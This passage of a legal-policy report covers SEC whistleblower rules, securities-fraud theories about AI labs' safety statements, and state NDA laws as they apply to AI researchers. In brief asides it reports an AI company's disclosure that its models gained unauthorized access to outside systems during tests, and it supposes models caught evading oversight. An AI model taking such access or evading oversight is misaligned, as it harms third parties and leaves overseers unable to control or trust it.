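The most recent case appears to be against the shoe retailer Foot Locker, which settled with the SEC on May 22, 2026. It was the first under SEC chair Paul Atkins, who succeeded Gary Gensler. Between July 2020 and June 2024, about 148 departing Foot Locker employees signed separation agreements in return for severance pay. They included senior executives and finance and legal staff, who are well placed to notice a securities violation.

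In the first part of the clause, Foot Locker accepted that the agreement did not prevent the employee from filing a charge with the SEC or taking part in its investigations. In the second, the employee was "waiving the right to receive any award of monetary or other benefits" that resulted. The carve-out in the first part was good but incomplete, and many of the agreements described earlier had nothing like it.

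*In the Matter of Foot Locker, Inc* (SEC, 2026) found a violation because employees had to waive possible awards to get their severance. The SEC found this even though it acknowledged that it knew of no attempt to enforce the waiver and of nobody who had stayed silent because of it.

Foot Locker started removing the waiver in March 2024, before SEC staff contacted it, but missed some templates, which contained the clause until June. Troutman Pepper Locke's *SEC Foot Locker Order Underscores Continued Focus on Whistleblower Protections* (2026) therefore overstates the removal when it says the company had fully removed the wording before the SEC contacted it. The SEC found only that removal had begun by then. It credited Foot Locker for cooperating and for acting promptly once contacted.

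The $148,000 penalty came to $1,000 per agreement, a rate that Debevoise's *SEC Blows the Whistle on Foot Locker* (2026) suggests could become a benchmark. The money went to the government, not to the people who had signed the agreements. Dick's Sporting Goods had bought Foot Locker in September 2025, so Foot Locker was no longer a listed company by the time of the order.

Lawyers disagree about what the case implies about the SEC's intentions. Troutman Pepper Locke sees continuity between Gensler and Atkins, while Debevoise thinks the current SEC "may be less active" but will still pursue clear violations. Enforcement so far fits Debevoise's view better. Gensler's SEC settled with seven companies in one day and with Two Sigma in his last days as chair. The SEC then brought no further case for sixteen months, about thirteen of them under Atkins. The SEC (2026) reported 348 enforcement actions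 for the year ending September 2026 and said it focused on serious violations such as fraud, market manipulation and insider trading, which do not obviously include a contract term that has caused no known harm.

### The charge of overreach

Lawyers who advise companies have complained about the rule for years. Holland & Knight's *Overblown?* (2022) called the SEC's enforcement aggressive before the agency had imposed any of the multimillion-dollar penalties. Even Andrew Ceresney, who ran the SEC's enforcement division when it charged KBR and later joined Debevoise, described the agency's interpretation as broad in *Settled Actions Reiterate SEC's Broad Interpretation of Rule 21F-17(a) Whistleblower Impediments*, written with June and Riewe.

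The critics' best argument is that the rule prohibits impeding people from "communicating" with the SEC, and an award waiver restricts no communication. The law firm Freshfields argues that Foot Locker's clause did not prohibit reporting or threaten anyone, and offered an "economic trade-off" of severance for a possible award. Another firm, Pillsbury, notes that the SEC brought the case without any apparent fraud or harm to investors. A company reading the rule in 2020 could honestly have thought that an express right to report was enough to comply.

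The SEC answers that Congress chose to encourage reporting with money, so a company that removes the money weakens the system. This is persuasive as a matter of policy. Investors also lose by the bargain, because they benefit from reports but have no say when a departing employee gives up the financial incentive to make one.

The case against award waivers is less secure as a reading of the rule's words. "Any action to impede" can include making a report less attractive, but then a generous pay rise for a worker with doubts might also count. The SEC could settle the question by amending the rule to forbid award waivers by name, which would also give companies fair notice. Clauses that require permission to report, or forbid reporting outright, don't raise this difficulty because they restrict the communication itself.

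In *United States Securities and Exchange Commission v. Collector's Coffee Inc. et al* (2021), a federal trial judge in the Southern District of New York upheld the rule and found that the company and its head, Mykalai Kontilai, had violated it. Troutman Pepper Locke is therefore wrong to repeat the common claim that every case has settled and that no court has tested the rule.

Collector's Coffee made investors promise not to contact government agencies to prompt an investigation. In a later settlement, two of them also promised not to initiate communications with the SEC, although they could respond to a subpoena. After learning that investors had answered an SEC subpoena, the company sued for breach of the agreement and told other investors about the lawsuit.

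The defendants argued that the SEC had no authority to make a rule covering any "person", that the rule violated their First Amendment right to free speech, and that it could not apply because the investors had never been employees. Judge Victor Marrero rejected all three arguments. Zuckerman Law's *SEC Prevails in Case Challenging its Anti-Gag Rule* explains that the First Amendment argument failed because the gag clause was void as contrary to public policy, and the Constitution does not protect a lawsuit to enforce an illegal clause.

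The ruling rejected the general claim that the SEC lacked the power to make the rule, though it is only one court's decision. It left the narrower complaint open because the clauses expressly barred contact with the SEC and the defendants had gone to court over them. The judge therefore did not have to decide whether wording alone or an award waiver violates the rule. No company has yet litigated either question to a decision.

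That is unlikely to change soon, because fighting the SEC would cost most companies far more than the penalty. Until May 2026, companies that settled also had to agree not to deny the SEC's findings in public. The SEC dropped this policy, which lawyers called its "gag" rule, four days before the Foot Locker order, so companies that settle from now on can publicly dispute its findings.

### What the fines have changed

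Companies respond to penalties imposed on others. D. E. Shaw sent its 2017 email because of the SEC's earlier cases, six years before the SEC charged it. Foot Locker began removing its waiver six months after the Monolith and D. E. Shaw settlements, possibly in response to them. After each new case, law firms tell clients to search their contracts, policies and training materials for similar wording.

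The rewriting has been incomplete, though. Both of those companies fixed some documents and missed others, and nine years after KBR the SEC charged seven public companies that had recently used award waivers. A company's contracts tend to accumulate in different departments, and someone has to find them.

The penalties may also be too small to make the search worthwhile. NYU's *$10 Million Penalty Against D.E. Shaw a Major Step in SEC's Enforcement* said the fine was more than twenty times the previous record and argued that it greatly changed companies' incentives. J.P. Morgan's penalty a few months later supported this view. But most penalties since then have been far lower, and the large ones fell on very rich financial firms. D. E. Shaw managed about $109 billion when it paid its $10 million.

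Foot Locker's $148,000 penalty is small compared with what the company would have saved if its waivers had deterred even one award-winning tip from the 148 employees in four years. Awards depend on penalties above $1 million, so any such tip would have cost the company at least that much. There is no sign that the waivers deterred one. A company deciding whether to check its templates would also have to consider legal fees and embarrassment, which may matter more than the fine to a well-known employer.

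Complying, by contrast, takes one sentence, and companies often make that sentence broader than the rule requires. D. E. Shaw's 2019 wording leaves employees "free to communicate directly with and provide Confidential Information, including documents" to any regulator or government agency about possible violations of any law. KBR's new statement likewise covered federal law in general. An AI lab that copied this language would free the researcher in Case 1 to take the omitted test result to an agency other than the SEC, which the rule alone would not do.

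## When a safety warning is also a securities report

The SEC's rule helps only people who have a possible securities violation to report, and few safety researchers would describe their worries that way. But a lab that misleads investors about how safe its models are may be committing securities fraud, and an employee who tells the SEC about it is reporting a securities violation as well as a danger. The argument has five premises:

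1. The lab sells securities.
2. It tells investors something about safety.
3. What it tells them is false or misleading.
4. The error matters to investors.
5. The employee tells the SEC.

The employee doesn't have to prove that fraud took place. Rule 21F-17 covers a "possible" violation, and the federal laws against retaliation generally require only a reasonable belief. But to punish the lab, the SEC would have to prove the first four premises. It would usually also have to prove that the lab knew its statement was false or was reckless about it, although negligence is enough for some charges over the sale of securities.

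### Private labs sell securities too

A share in a company is a security whether or not it trades on an exchange. The SEC's Rule 10b-5, the main federal ban on securities fraud, covers misleading statements in connection with the purchase or sale of any security. It therefore applies when a private lab raises money from venture capitalists and when OpenAI's staff sell their shares in tender offers.

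The SEC does pursue start-ups. In August 2026 it filed settled charges against a small AI company that had raised more than $5.3 million from over 4,000 investors, alleging misstatements about revenue, valuation and customer demand (*GenesisAI Corp. and Archil Cheishvili*, 2026). *The First Real Test* (2026), by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, describes a case closer to safety. The SEC alleged that the former chief executive of Stimwave, a start-up that made an implanted nerve-stimulation device, defrauded investors of about $41 million. One implanted component was a piece of plastic that did nothing, and the executive had falsely told investors that the US Food and Drug Administration had approved the device.

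So the first premise holds for all the large American labs, though it probably did not hold for OpenAI in its early years as a nonprofit.

### What labs tell investors about safety

Anthropic has given investors the most detailed account of AI danger, because it had to publish a prospectus before selling shares to the public. *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026) reports 93 pages of risk factors, compared with 38 in the filing by SpaceX, which owns xAI. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction, the Pentagon* (Nolan, 2026) quotes the company's warning of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity".

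Statements about past events are more useful to a whistleblower than general warnings, because documents can contradict them. Anthropic disclosed that four of its models had gained unauthorized access to other organisations' real systems during cybersecurity tests, as Mills (2026) reports in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*. It said it had found no evidence of the models pursuing goals beyond their assigned tasks or trying to evade oversight. Nothing public suggests this is untrue, but an employee who knew of contrary evidence when Anthropic filed the prospectus would have a specific statement to report to the SEC.

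A company can also mislead investors outside its official filings. The SEC accused the founder of the truck maker Nikola of doing so in tweets, media appearances and a video of a prototype that seemed to be driving but was rolling downhill. Quinn Emanuel notes that Nikola paid a $125 million penalty without admitting or denying the findings. By the same reasoning, a risk report on a listed lab's website could count as a statement to investors, since anyone reading it can buy the shares. An employee of a private lab would want some sign that the report reached investors, such as a mention in fundraising material.

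### When a statement about safety is misleading

General assurances are a weak basis for a fraud claim. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) calls the company's corporate structure "consistent with our commitment to artificial intelligence ('AI') safety and responsibility", a description that would be very hard to prove false. Labaton, a law firm that represents investors, argues in *Consequences Clear for Firms that are AI Washing* that companies face strong claims when their statements about AI are "specific and verifiable".

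Silence is usually not fraud either. In *Macquarie v. Moab* (2024), the Supreme Court held that an omission violates Rule 10b-5's ban on misleading statements only if it makes something the company did say misleading. In Case 1, where the lab left a failed safety test out of its risk report, the claim is strong if readers would take the report's list of tests to be complete. If the lab had published nothing, hiding the failure might not have broken any securities law. This favors secretive labs, though listed companies can withhold less because SEC rules require them to describe their main risks.

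A warning can also mislead if it presents something that has already happened as a mere possibility. Secretariat's *Trends in AI Related Securities Class Actions Through 2025* (2026) describes a suit in which investors alleged that the advertising company The Trade Desk misled them by continuing to describe its AI risks in generic terms after problems had surfaced internally. A lab that warned only that its models "could" evade oversight would be open to the same accusation if it had already caught them doing so.

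Statements of opinion are harder to challenge than statements of fact. If a lab writes that it believes a model's risk is low, a researcher's disagreement doesn't make the statement fraudulent. Under *Omnicare* (2015), a Supreme Court case about registration statements, an investor has to show that the company did not hold the opinion or that it made the opinion misleading by leaving out facts. A researcher who has management's own memo calling the risk high therefore has much stronger evidence than one who only disagrees with management's reading of the test results.

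Fraud is harder to show when a company has frankly warned investors of the risk. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, complains that the company mentions existential risk only briefly and plays down the danger "quite a lot". That criticism may be fair, but it makes a weak fraud claim because investors who read the filing do learn that Anthropic thinks AI could be catastrophic. An employee who told the SEC only that AI might kill everyone would be repeating a risk factor the company had already published.

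### Why a safety failure might matter to investors

A misstatement is fraud only if it is material, meaning that a reasonable investor would probably consider it important. In *Basic v. Levinson* (1988), the Supreme Court told courts to decide whether a possible future event is material by weighing its probability and its magnitude. This test helps a whistleblower who reports a small chance of an enormous disaster.

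Anthropic told investors that developing models too fast for its safety measures could lead to incidents and regulatory intervention that "could adversely affect our business", as Ortutay reports. It also warned that the entire insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident, according to Nolan. These warnings would make it hard for Anthropic to argue later that investors don't care about serious safety failures.

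A good precedent from another industry is Boeing's 2022 agreement to pay $200 million to settle SEC charges that it had misled investors about the safety of the 737 MAX after its crashes. The SEC only had to decide whether Boeing had been honest about what it knew, not whether the plane should fly.

Securities law protects investors, whose interests can differ from the public's. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*, objects that the company says little about the risks to everyone else. A danger that harms only outsiders and never hurts the lab may not be material, however many people it threatens. The gap between investors' interests and the public's is smaller for catastrophic risks, since a disaster traced to one lab would probably ruin it, and largest for harms nobody could trace. A single failed test may also be immaterial to a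 company worth $1.5 trillion unless it would delay a product or contradict a prominent claim.

There is little case law on this kind of report. CRA (2026), an economic consultancy, counted 87 securities class actions over AI-related statements between 2021 and early 2026. Law360 (2026) sorts such suits into claims that a company exaggerated its AI, claims that a product didn't work as advertised, and ordinary fraud claims involving AI. Investors in these cases typically complain that the AI was worse than promised, whereas a lab employee would complain that it was more dangerous, and in some cases more capable, than promised.

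### The 2024 complaint against OpenAI

The best-known attempt to involve the SEC in AI safety was about contracts and did not test the five-premise argument. In June 2024, one or more anonymous whistleblowers filed a complaint about OpenAI's agreements. Their lawyer, Stephen Kohn, sent a follow-up letter on July 1 to Gensler, then the SEC's chair. Senator Chuck Grassley's office gave the letter to the press, and it became public on July 13.

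KKC's *Leaked SEC Whistleblower Complaint Challenges OpenAI on Illegal Non-Disclosure Agreements* (2024), from Kohn's law firm, lists four alleged defects:

- The non-disparagement clauses had no exemption for reporting securities violations to the SEC.
- Employees needed the company's consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities.
- Employees had to keep the agreements themselves confidential, although the terms were unlawful.
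- Employees had to give up whistleblower awards.

Kohn asked the SEC to inspect every OpenAI contract with an NDA and to fine the company for all the improper ones. He also wanted OpenAI to tell past and current employees about the violations and their right to report, and to correct the "culture of secrecy" that its agreements had created.

The SEC had already fined KBR for a consent requirement and Monolith for a waiver of whistleblower awards, so the complaint was strong if it described the agreements accurately. But a successful complaint would protect fewer disclosures than Kohn's firm implied, because the SEC's rule covers only some of the "legitimate concerns about AI safety" that the firm said the contracts kept from federal regulators. Kohn's letter also relied on President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025.

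Grassley (2024) wrote to Altman on August 1 and asked for answers within two weeks. He asked whether OpenAI had removed the restrictive terms and requested copies of the new agreements. He also asked how many employees had sought permission since 2023 to disclose information to federal authorities, and whether OpenAI had let them. A low number would have been hard to interpret, because employees afraid of OpenAI would be unlikely to ask for its permission to report the company. He also asked how many SEC investigations OpenAI had faced since 2023, and the basis and outcome of each.

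Kohn said the SEC had responded to the complaint, but The Washington Post could not determine whether the agency had opened an investigation (*OpenAI illegally stopped staff from sharing dangers, whistleblowers say*). No charge or penalty is publicly known, nor any announcement that the SEC has closed the matter. The SEC usually keeps investigations confidential and often drops them without saying so, which means the lack of news doesn't show that it found nothing wrong. It generally has five years to seek a penalty, so it could still act on agreements that OpenAI used in the spring of 2024.

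### Who is protected from retaliation

Protection against dismissal comes mainly from two statutes, which differ in the employers and listeners they cover.

Dodd-Frank protects employees of both private and listed companies, but only if they qualify as whistleblowers. Arnold & Porter's *Supreme Court to Whistleblowers* (2018) quotes the definition, which requires a person to give the SEC "information relating to a violation of the securities laws". Digital Realty Trust, a property company, fired Paul Somers after he had reported concerns internally but not to the SEC. A federal appeals court still allowed him to sue under Dodd-Frank.

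In *Digital Realty Trust v. Somers* (2018), the Supreme Court unanimously reversed that decision. According to Goodwin's *U.S. Supreme Court Restricts Reach of Dodd-Frank Whistleblower Protections* (2018), Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg reasoned that the definition was clear and that the law's core objective was "to motivate people who know of securities law violations to tell the SEC".

The result is awkward for AI labs, which encourage staff to raise safety concerns internally. An employee who does so at a private lab can lose their job before Dodd-Frank protects them. To be sure of that protection, the employee has to write to the SEC before, or at the same time as, complaining to a manager. This is a bad incentive because a manager can often fix a safety problem much faster than the SEC can.

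Sarbanes-Oxley partly fills this gap. It can protect employees who report to a supervisor, a federal regulator or a member of Congress. The employee must reasonably believe that the reported conduct is mail, wire, bank or securities fraud, a breach of an SEC rule, or another federal offense involving fraud against shareholders. They must also complain to the Labor Department within 180 days of the retaliation, and Moberly's figures suggest that few such complaints succeed.

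The Sarbanes-Oxley Act's whistleblower provision covers employees of listed companies and certain subsidiaries. In *Lawson v. FMR* (2014), the Supreme Court extended it to employees of a listed company's private contractors. That ruling might protect someone at an outside firm that tests a listed lab's models, although lower courts have tended to require a connection between the reported fraud and the listed company.

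| Who receives the report of suspected investor fraud | Employee of a private lab | Employee of a listed lab |
|---|---|---|
| The SEC | Dodd-Frank | Dodd-Frank and Sarbanes-Oxley |
| A supervisor at the lab | Neither | Sarbanes-Oxley |
| A journalist or the public | Neither | Neither |

### What a stock market listing changes

Most of the leading American labs are now on the listed side of that table. Google DeepMind belongs to Alphabet, which, like Meta, has been listed for years. xAI's owner, SpaceX, went public in June 2026. Anthropic's registration took effect on November 18, 2026, and the company expected trading on Nasdaq to begin the next day (Anthropic, 2026).

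OpenAI is the main exception. In June 2026 it filed confidential paperwork for a share sale, according to ABC News' *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO* (2026), but the company does not plan to go public until next year, according to Ortutay's *Anthropic set to begin trading after pricing its stock at $83* (2026). In 2024, Broad-Cavanagh's *Governor Newsom Vetoes SB 1047, Rejecting AI Whistleblower Protections* used OpenAI as an example of a company whose staff Sarbanes-Oxley does not protect. That is probably still true, because the statute covers companies that have registered securities or must file public reports, and a draft filing neither registers securities nor requires a company to file public reports.

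For an Anthropic employee, the biggest change is protection for internal reports. An employee fired in October 2026 for telling a manager that the company was deceiving investors would probably have had no claim under Sarbanes-Oxley, but an employee fired for the same complaint in December could have one.

A listed company must also publish regular reports, which gives employees more statements to check. Under Section 11 of the Securities Act, investors can sue over a materially false registration statement without proving that the company meant to deceive them. CRA found Section 11 claims more often in AI-related class actions than in others. The threat of such suits gives a lab's lawyers a reason to listen when a researcher says a safety claim is wrong.

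These benefits may not extend to Google DeepMind's researchers in London. American courts have generally refused to apply either statute's anti-retaliation protections to people who work abroad, even when their employer's shares trade in New York.

### The three disclosures under securities law

Case 1 may qualify if the lab's risk report implies that the model passed every test and investors would care about the omitted failure. If the researcher then reports it to the SEC, Rule 21F-17 overrides the NDA and Dodd-Frank bars the lab from retaliating. A researcher who goes to another federal regulator instead loses both protections and has only Sarbanes-Oxley, which applies if the lab is publicly listed. None of the three covers a report made only to a state agency, although California's SB 53 has its own ban on certain false safety statements.

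Securities law generally doesn't help the researcher in Case 2. Calling the report a fraud complaint wouldn't change that, because the researcher has to actually believe that a violation may have occurred. The situation becomes Case 1 only if the researcher finds that the test results conflict with what the lab has told investors.

The public warning in Case 3 falls outside the SEC's rule, and probably outside Sarbanes-Oxley too. In 2011 the federal appeals court that covers California held that Sarbanes-Oxley did not protect two Boeing auditors who took their concerns to a newspaper. The researcher may still send the SEC evidence that the lab misled investors, but doing so doesn't exempt the public warning from the non-disparagement clause.

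### Whether the SEC could act on a report

The SEC does not certify that a prospectus is true, as Anthropic had to state on the cover of its prospectus. The agency therefore depends partly on insiders to find out when a safety claim is false. It is also building some expertise, and Law360 reports that its cyber and emerging technologies unit is examining whether companies describe their AI accurately.

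The SEC may not need much technical knowledge to assess a report like Case 1. Its lawyers can compare the lab's public statement with the internal test result without working out how likely the model is to cause a disaster. They would need outside help to judge whether the failure was serious enough to matter to investors, but they face similar questions about medical devices and aircraft. Such a report also alleges fraud, which suits the current SEC's priorities better than a complaint about contract wording does.

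The SEC's mandate is a bigger problem than its expertise. The SEC can fine a lab for misleading investors and seek court orders against further fraud, but it has no general power to stop a company from training or releasing a dangerous model. A lab could satisfy the agency by disclosing the danger to investors and then proceeding anyway. The SEC may pass a tip to some other authorities, but it doesn't have to.

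The SEC is also slow. It charged GenesisAI about 20 months after the alleged misconduct ended, and Boeing more than three years after the second 737 MAX crash. A researcher worried about a model due for release next month would need to tell someone who can act sooner, though a prompt report to the SEC could still protect their job.

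## State and federal NDA laws passed after #MeToo

The SEC's rule lets an AI lab employee report a misleading safety claim to one agency. Some newer laws, written with sexual harassment in mind, might let the same employee take it to a newspaper. Chen, Ma and Zhang count fourteen states that restricted NDAs between 2018 and 2022 (*Anti-Harassment Policy and the Startup Labor Market*, 2026). Most of these laws cover only harassment, discrimination and similar mistreatment, so they don't help a researcher worried about a dangerous model, but California and Washington used broader language.

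### The problem of secret settlements

The film producer Harvey Weinstein kept accusers quiet for decades with confidential settlements, until journalists exposed the pattern in 2017. The Olympic gymnast McKayla Maroney, one of more than 200 people abused by the team doctor Larry Nassar, had signed a settlement that reportedly carried a $100,000 penalty for speaking about the abuse. Such settlements kept victims from warning future victims and from finding out that others had been through the same thing.

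The law gave these people little help. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Settlement and nondisparagement agreements* (2021) points out that truth is a defense to a defamation claim but not to a claim for breaking a non-disparagement clause.

California's first remedy, SB 820, took effect in 2019 and covered only harassment and discrimination based on sex. Ifeoma Ozoma's dispute with Pinterest exposed the gap, because Ozoma alleged racial as well as other discrimination. Ozoma believed that Pinterest could sue over any public mention of it and leave Ozoma bankrupt. About a year after leaving, Ozoma spoke publicly anyway, angered by the company's public support for Black Lives Matter. The legislature then passed SB 331, which since 2022 has extended the protection to race, religion, disability and the other categories in the state's civil rights law.

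The main laws differ in the misconduct they cover, the agreements they apply to and what an employer risks by ignoring them.

| Law | Misconduct covered | Agreements covered | Consequence for the employer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal Speak Out Act (2022) | Sexual harassment and assault | Those signed before the dispute | Cannot enforce the clause |
| California, SB 820 as widened by SB 331 | Harassment, discrimination and related retaliation | Settlements of claims already filed | Cannot enforce the clause |
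| California, Government Code 12964.5 | Any "unlawful acts in the workplace" | Employment and separation agreements | Cannot enforce the clause, and has broken civil rights law |
| New York | Discrimination, harassment and retaliation | Settlements; some limits on job contracts | Cannot enforce the clause, and may lose the settlement's protection |
| New Jersey (2019) | Discrimination, harassment and retaliation | Employment contracts and settlements | Cannot enforce the clause |
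| Washington (2022) | The same, plus wage violations, sexual assault and breaches of a "clear mandate of public policy" | Almost any agreement with a worker | Owes at least $10,000 and legal fees |
| Illinois, as amended for 2026 | Any breach of employment law; any unlawful conduct, if the report goes to officials | Employment, separation and settlement agreements | Owes damages and legal fees if it loses in court |

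### Clauses signed before anything has happened

An NDA that someone signs on their first day is the easiest kind to challenge, because the signer cannot know what it will later conceal. The federal *Speak Out Act* (2022) makes such a clause unenforceable in a sexual harassment or sexual assault dispute if the person agreed to it "before the dispute arises". The Act provides for no fines or damages, so an employer can keep including the clause in every contract. It also lets employers protect trade secrets and proprietary information.

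Congress did not define when a dispute arises. Suppose a manager harasses an employee in March, and the employee signs a severance agreement in May and makes a complaint in July. The gag clause in the May agreement is enforceable if the dispute began with the harassment, but not if it began with the complaint. Troutman Pepper (2023) thinks the first reading is more likely, while the CHRO Association's *Congress Passes Law Limiting NDAs* treats the question as one for the courts.

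Under *N.Y. General Obligations Law Section 5-336*, an employment contract made since 2020 cannot stop a worker from disclosing facts about a future discrimination claim unless it tells the worker that they may still speak to the police, civil rights agencies, the attorney general or their own lawyer. An employer that includes this notice can apparently still forbid the worker to speak to a journalist.

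Washington's Silenced No More Act went furthest. It covers employees, job applicants, former staff and independent contractors, and it voids forbidden clauses in employment contracts that people signed before the law existed. Washington law also governs any gag clause signed by a resident of the state, including someone in Seattle who works remotely for a lab in San Francisco.

### Settlements, and whether victims should be able to choose secrecy

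NDAs in settlements are harder to regulate because by then the victim knows what happened and may want it kept private, and the employer is usually offering money. States have taken different approaches.

New York allows secrecy about the facts of a complaint only if it is "the complainant's preference". The complainant has up to 21 days to consider the clause and at least seven days after signing to change their mind. The 21 days were a mandatory wait until an amendment in November 2023, as Lavin (2023) explains in *New York Employment Law Update*. The New York Legislature's *Civil Practice Law and Rules § 5003-b* still requires the full wait once a case is in court.

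Under the same amendment, an employer cannot enforce the complainant's release of the discrimination claim if the settlement makes the complainant pay a fixed sum, or hand back the settlement money, for breaking the gag clause. The employer could then pay for a settlement and still face the lawsuit, which gives it a much stronger reason to redraft than the loss of a gag clause it might never have used.

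Illinois also allows secrecy when the employee chooses it, but has stricter rules for documenting that choice. *Public Act 104-0320*, in force since January 2026, requires the employee's preference to be documented and the employer to pay for the secrecy separately from the release of claims. An employer may not simply write into the agreement that the employee preferred secrecy.

California and Washington don't let employees agree to keep the facts of their claims secret in exchange for a settlement. In California, someone who has filed a claim can still ask for their name and identifying details to stay secret, unless a public agency or official is a party to the settlement. Washington's narrower 2018 law exempted settlements, but the state repealed that law in 2022 and, as Ballard Spahr notes, dropped the exemption with it.

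One reason to let victims choose confidentiality is privacy, because a person who has been harassed may dread every future employer knowing about it. Employers also pay partly for silence, so a victim who cannot promise it may be offered less money or may have to go through a public trial. Business groups told the California committee that NDAs help avoid legal disputes and can benefit everyone involved.

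The privacy argument is weaker than it sounds, because victims can keep quiet without signing a contract, and California's rule on identity protects a victim's name without concealing the employer's conduct. The argument about money is stronger, since some victims probably do settle for less under a ban. But the secrecy they would have been paid for also keeps other workers from learning about a harasser, and those workers have no say in the agreement. It is also hard to tell whether a victim really wants secrecy or wants it only because of the employer's offer. Illinois's separate payment shows how much the employer is paying for secrecy, but it doesn't remove the pressure to accept.

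The privacy argument does not apply to a researcher who has seen a dangerous test result, because the researcher has no private injury to conceal and the people at risk are not parties to the agreement.

### Savage v. Township of Neptune

New Jersey's law makes a settlement term unenforceable if it has the "purpose or effect" of concealing the details of a discrimination, retaliation or harassment claim. This raised the question of whether the law covered non-disparagement clauses, which on their face only forbid criticism.

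Christine Savage, a police sergeant, sued the Neptune police department for sexual harassment, discrimination and retaliation. The settlement barred both sides from making statements about past behavior that would tend to disparage the other. Savage later discussed the matter with a television reporter, and the defendants asked a court to enforce the agreement. The trial court ruled against Savage.

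In May 2024 the New Jersey Supreme Court ruled for Savage. Pospis Law's *NJ Supreme Court Holds “Non-Disparagement” Provision in Employment Discrimination Agreement Was Unenforceable* (2024) reproduces the court's reasoning that the clause was broad enough to stop people from describing an employer's discrimination, and that the defendants had tried to use it to do so. Savage's lawyer, quoted in News From The States' *N.J. high court sides with former cop in town’s disparagement claim*, said the court had rejected any distinction between non-disparagement and nondisclosure clauses when both can silence victims.

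The decision is a useful precedent for reading similar statutes because the court judged the clause by its effect rather than its label, so an employer cannot avoid the law by renaming a secrecy clause. But the decision doesn't extend New Jersey's law to other subjects, so it wouldn't help a former lab employee there who warned about an AI model.

### California's "unlawful acts in the workplace"

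SB 331 also widened a second California statute, section 12964.5 of the Government Code. The legislature had created that section's limits on gag clauses in 2018 through SB 1300, but they covered only agreements that an employee signs to get or keep a job or to receive a raise or bonus. Employers could still demand silence in a severance package until SB 331 extended the limits to those agreements.

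California Government Code § 12964.5, last amended in 2021, protects the disclosure of "information about unlawful acts in the workplace", including harassment, discrimination and "any other conduct that the employee has reasonable cause to believe is unlawful". An employee who is mistaken is still protected if the belief was reasonable. The section does not specify who may receive the information, so an employee may tell a regulator, a colleague or a reporter.

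A gag clause that restricts what people may say about workplace conditions must also include a sentence, closely following the statute's wording, that says nothing in the agreement prevents them from discussing unlawful acts in the workplace. An employer offering a separation agreement must tell the employee that they may consult a lawyer and give them at least five business days to do so. OpenAI's old seven-day deadline would usually have met that five-day minimum, which suggests that the requirement is modest.

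The Senate committee's analysis illustrates the scope of "unlawful" with two examples about a restaurant. The owner could make staff promise not to say that the hamburgers taste bad, because bad hamburgers are legal, but could not use a non-disparagement clause to stop them from revealing that the kitchen uses spoiled meat in violation of health codes. Health codes protect customers, so at least the committee did not think the section was only about how employers treat their staff. The committee was equally clear that employers may forbid criticism of "perfectly legal matters".

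### Can an employee publicly reveal a breach of SB 53?

California's AI law, SB 53, prohibits a frontier developer from making a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). It also prohibits the largest developers from misstating whether they follow their own safety frameworks. A lab that publishes a misleading risk report may therefore have acted unlawfully, and section 12964.5 protects the disclosure of unlawful conduct to anyone. It would follow that a California lab cannot use a gag clause to stop an employee from telling the public that the report is misleading.

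Section 12964.5 could add considerable protection, because SB 53's own whistleblower provisions cover disclosures only to the Attorney General, federal authorities, managers and certain colleagues, as *What SB 53, California’s new AI law, does* explains. The argument does not depend on SB 53 alone. Deceiving investors is also unlawful, so section 12964.5 might let a California employee describe to a journalist a fraud that Rule 21F-17 only lets them describe to the SEC.

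No court appears to have considered the argument, and a lab's lawyers would have several answers to it.

The most serious difficulty is the phrase "in the workplace". A lab's staff write a misleading risk report at work, but the lab publishes it to the world, and most of the people it misleads are outside the lab. The section is part of California's civil rights law, and its two named examples, harassment and discrimination, both happen to workers. Judges often interpret a general phrase at the end of a list in light of the specific items before it. Read that way, "any other conduct" would mean other mistreatment of staff, such as unpaid wages or unsafe machinery.

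The employee's best reply is the committee's example of spoiled meat. The restaurant harms its customers, but the wrongdoing takes place in the kitchen. Similarly, lab employees who run a failed test and leave it out of the report do so at their desks. The legislature also chose broader words than "any other unlawful employment practice", a phrase it uses elsewhere in the same section. The employee probably has the stronger argument, but the committee was analysing an early draft of SB 331, and a judge who found the statute's text clear would not need to consult that analysis.

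Under an exception in the statute, employers may still protect trade secrets, proprietary material and confidential information "that does not involve unlawful acts in the workplace". It is unclear whether the quoted phrase limits all three categories or only confidential information. If it limits only confidential information, a lab could call the omitted test result proprietary and keep it secret even though it proves the report misleading. If it limits all three, the result loses its protection because it is evidence of the unlawful act.

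No comma separates the limit from the final category, which slightly favors the lab's reading. But under that reading an employer could defeat the section by labeling the evidence "proprietary," so the statute's purpose favors the employee. The California Civil Rights Department's *Employment, Separation, and Settlement Agreements* (2022), the state's official guidance, repeats the three categories in the same order and does not resolve the question.

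An employee can reduce this risk by disclosing only the alleged breach, for example by saying that the published report leaves out a serious test that the model failed. Publishing the test questions and the model's answers would reveal much more, possibly including something dangerous. But even the short statement reveals a confidential result, and a lab could sue over it under trade secret law as well as under the contract.

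The employee must also have reasonable cause to think that the statement broke the law. PolicyRisk's *California SB 53* notes that SB 53 exempts reasonable statements made in good faith. A lab that interpreted an ambiguous test generously may well be exempt, while one whose managers asked for the failure to be removed probably would not be. The subject of the statement also matters. The California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) defines catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material" risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or of damage above $1 billion, so hiding a model's tendency to be rude would not count.

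Finally, a lab might argue that the legislature deliberately kept SB 53's list of who may receive disclosures short, and did not intend an older statute to extend it to the whole public. This is the lab's weakest argument, because the list determines whom the Act itself protects from punishment, and PolicyRisk describes the Act's remedies as an addition to other state whistleblower protections.

Even if the employee wins every point, section 12964.5 only makes the gag clause unenforceable. It does not require a lab to keep employing someone who told a newspaper about its misleading safety report, so the argument is most useful to people who have already left.

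### Washington's "clear mandate of public policy"

Of these laws, only Washington's might cover conduct that breaks no statute. *RCW 49.44.211* voids clauses that hide several kinds of conduct the worker reasonably believed to be illegal, such as harassment and wage violations. It also covers conduct "recognized as against a clear mandate of public policy".

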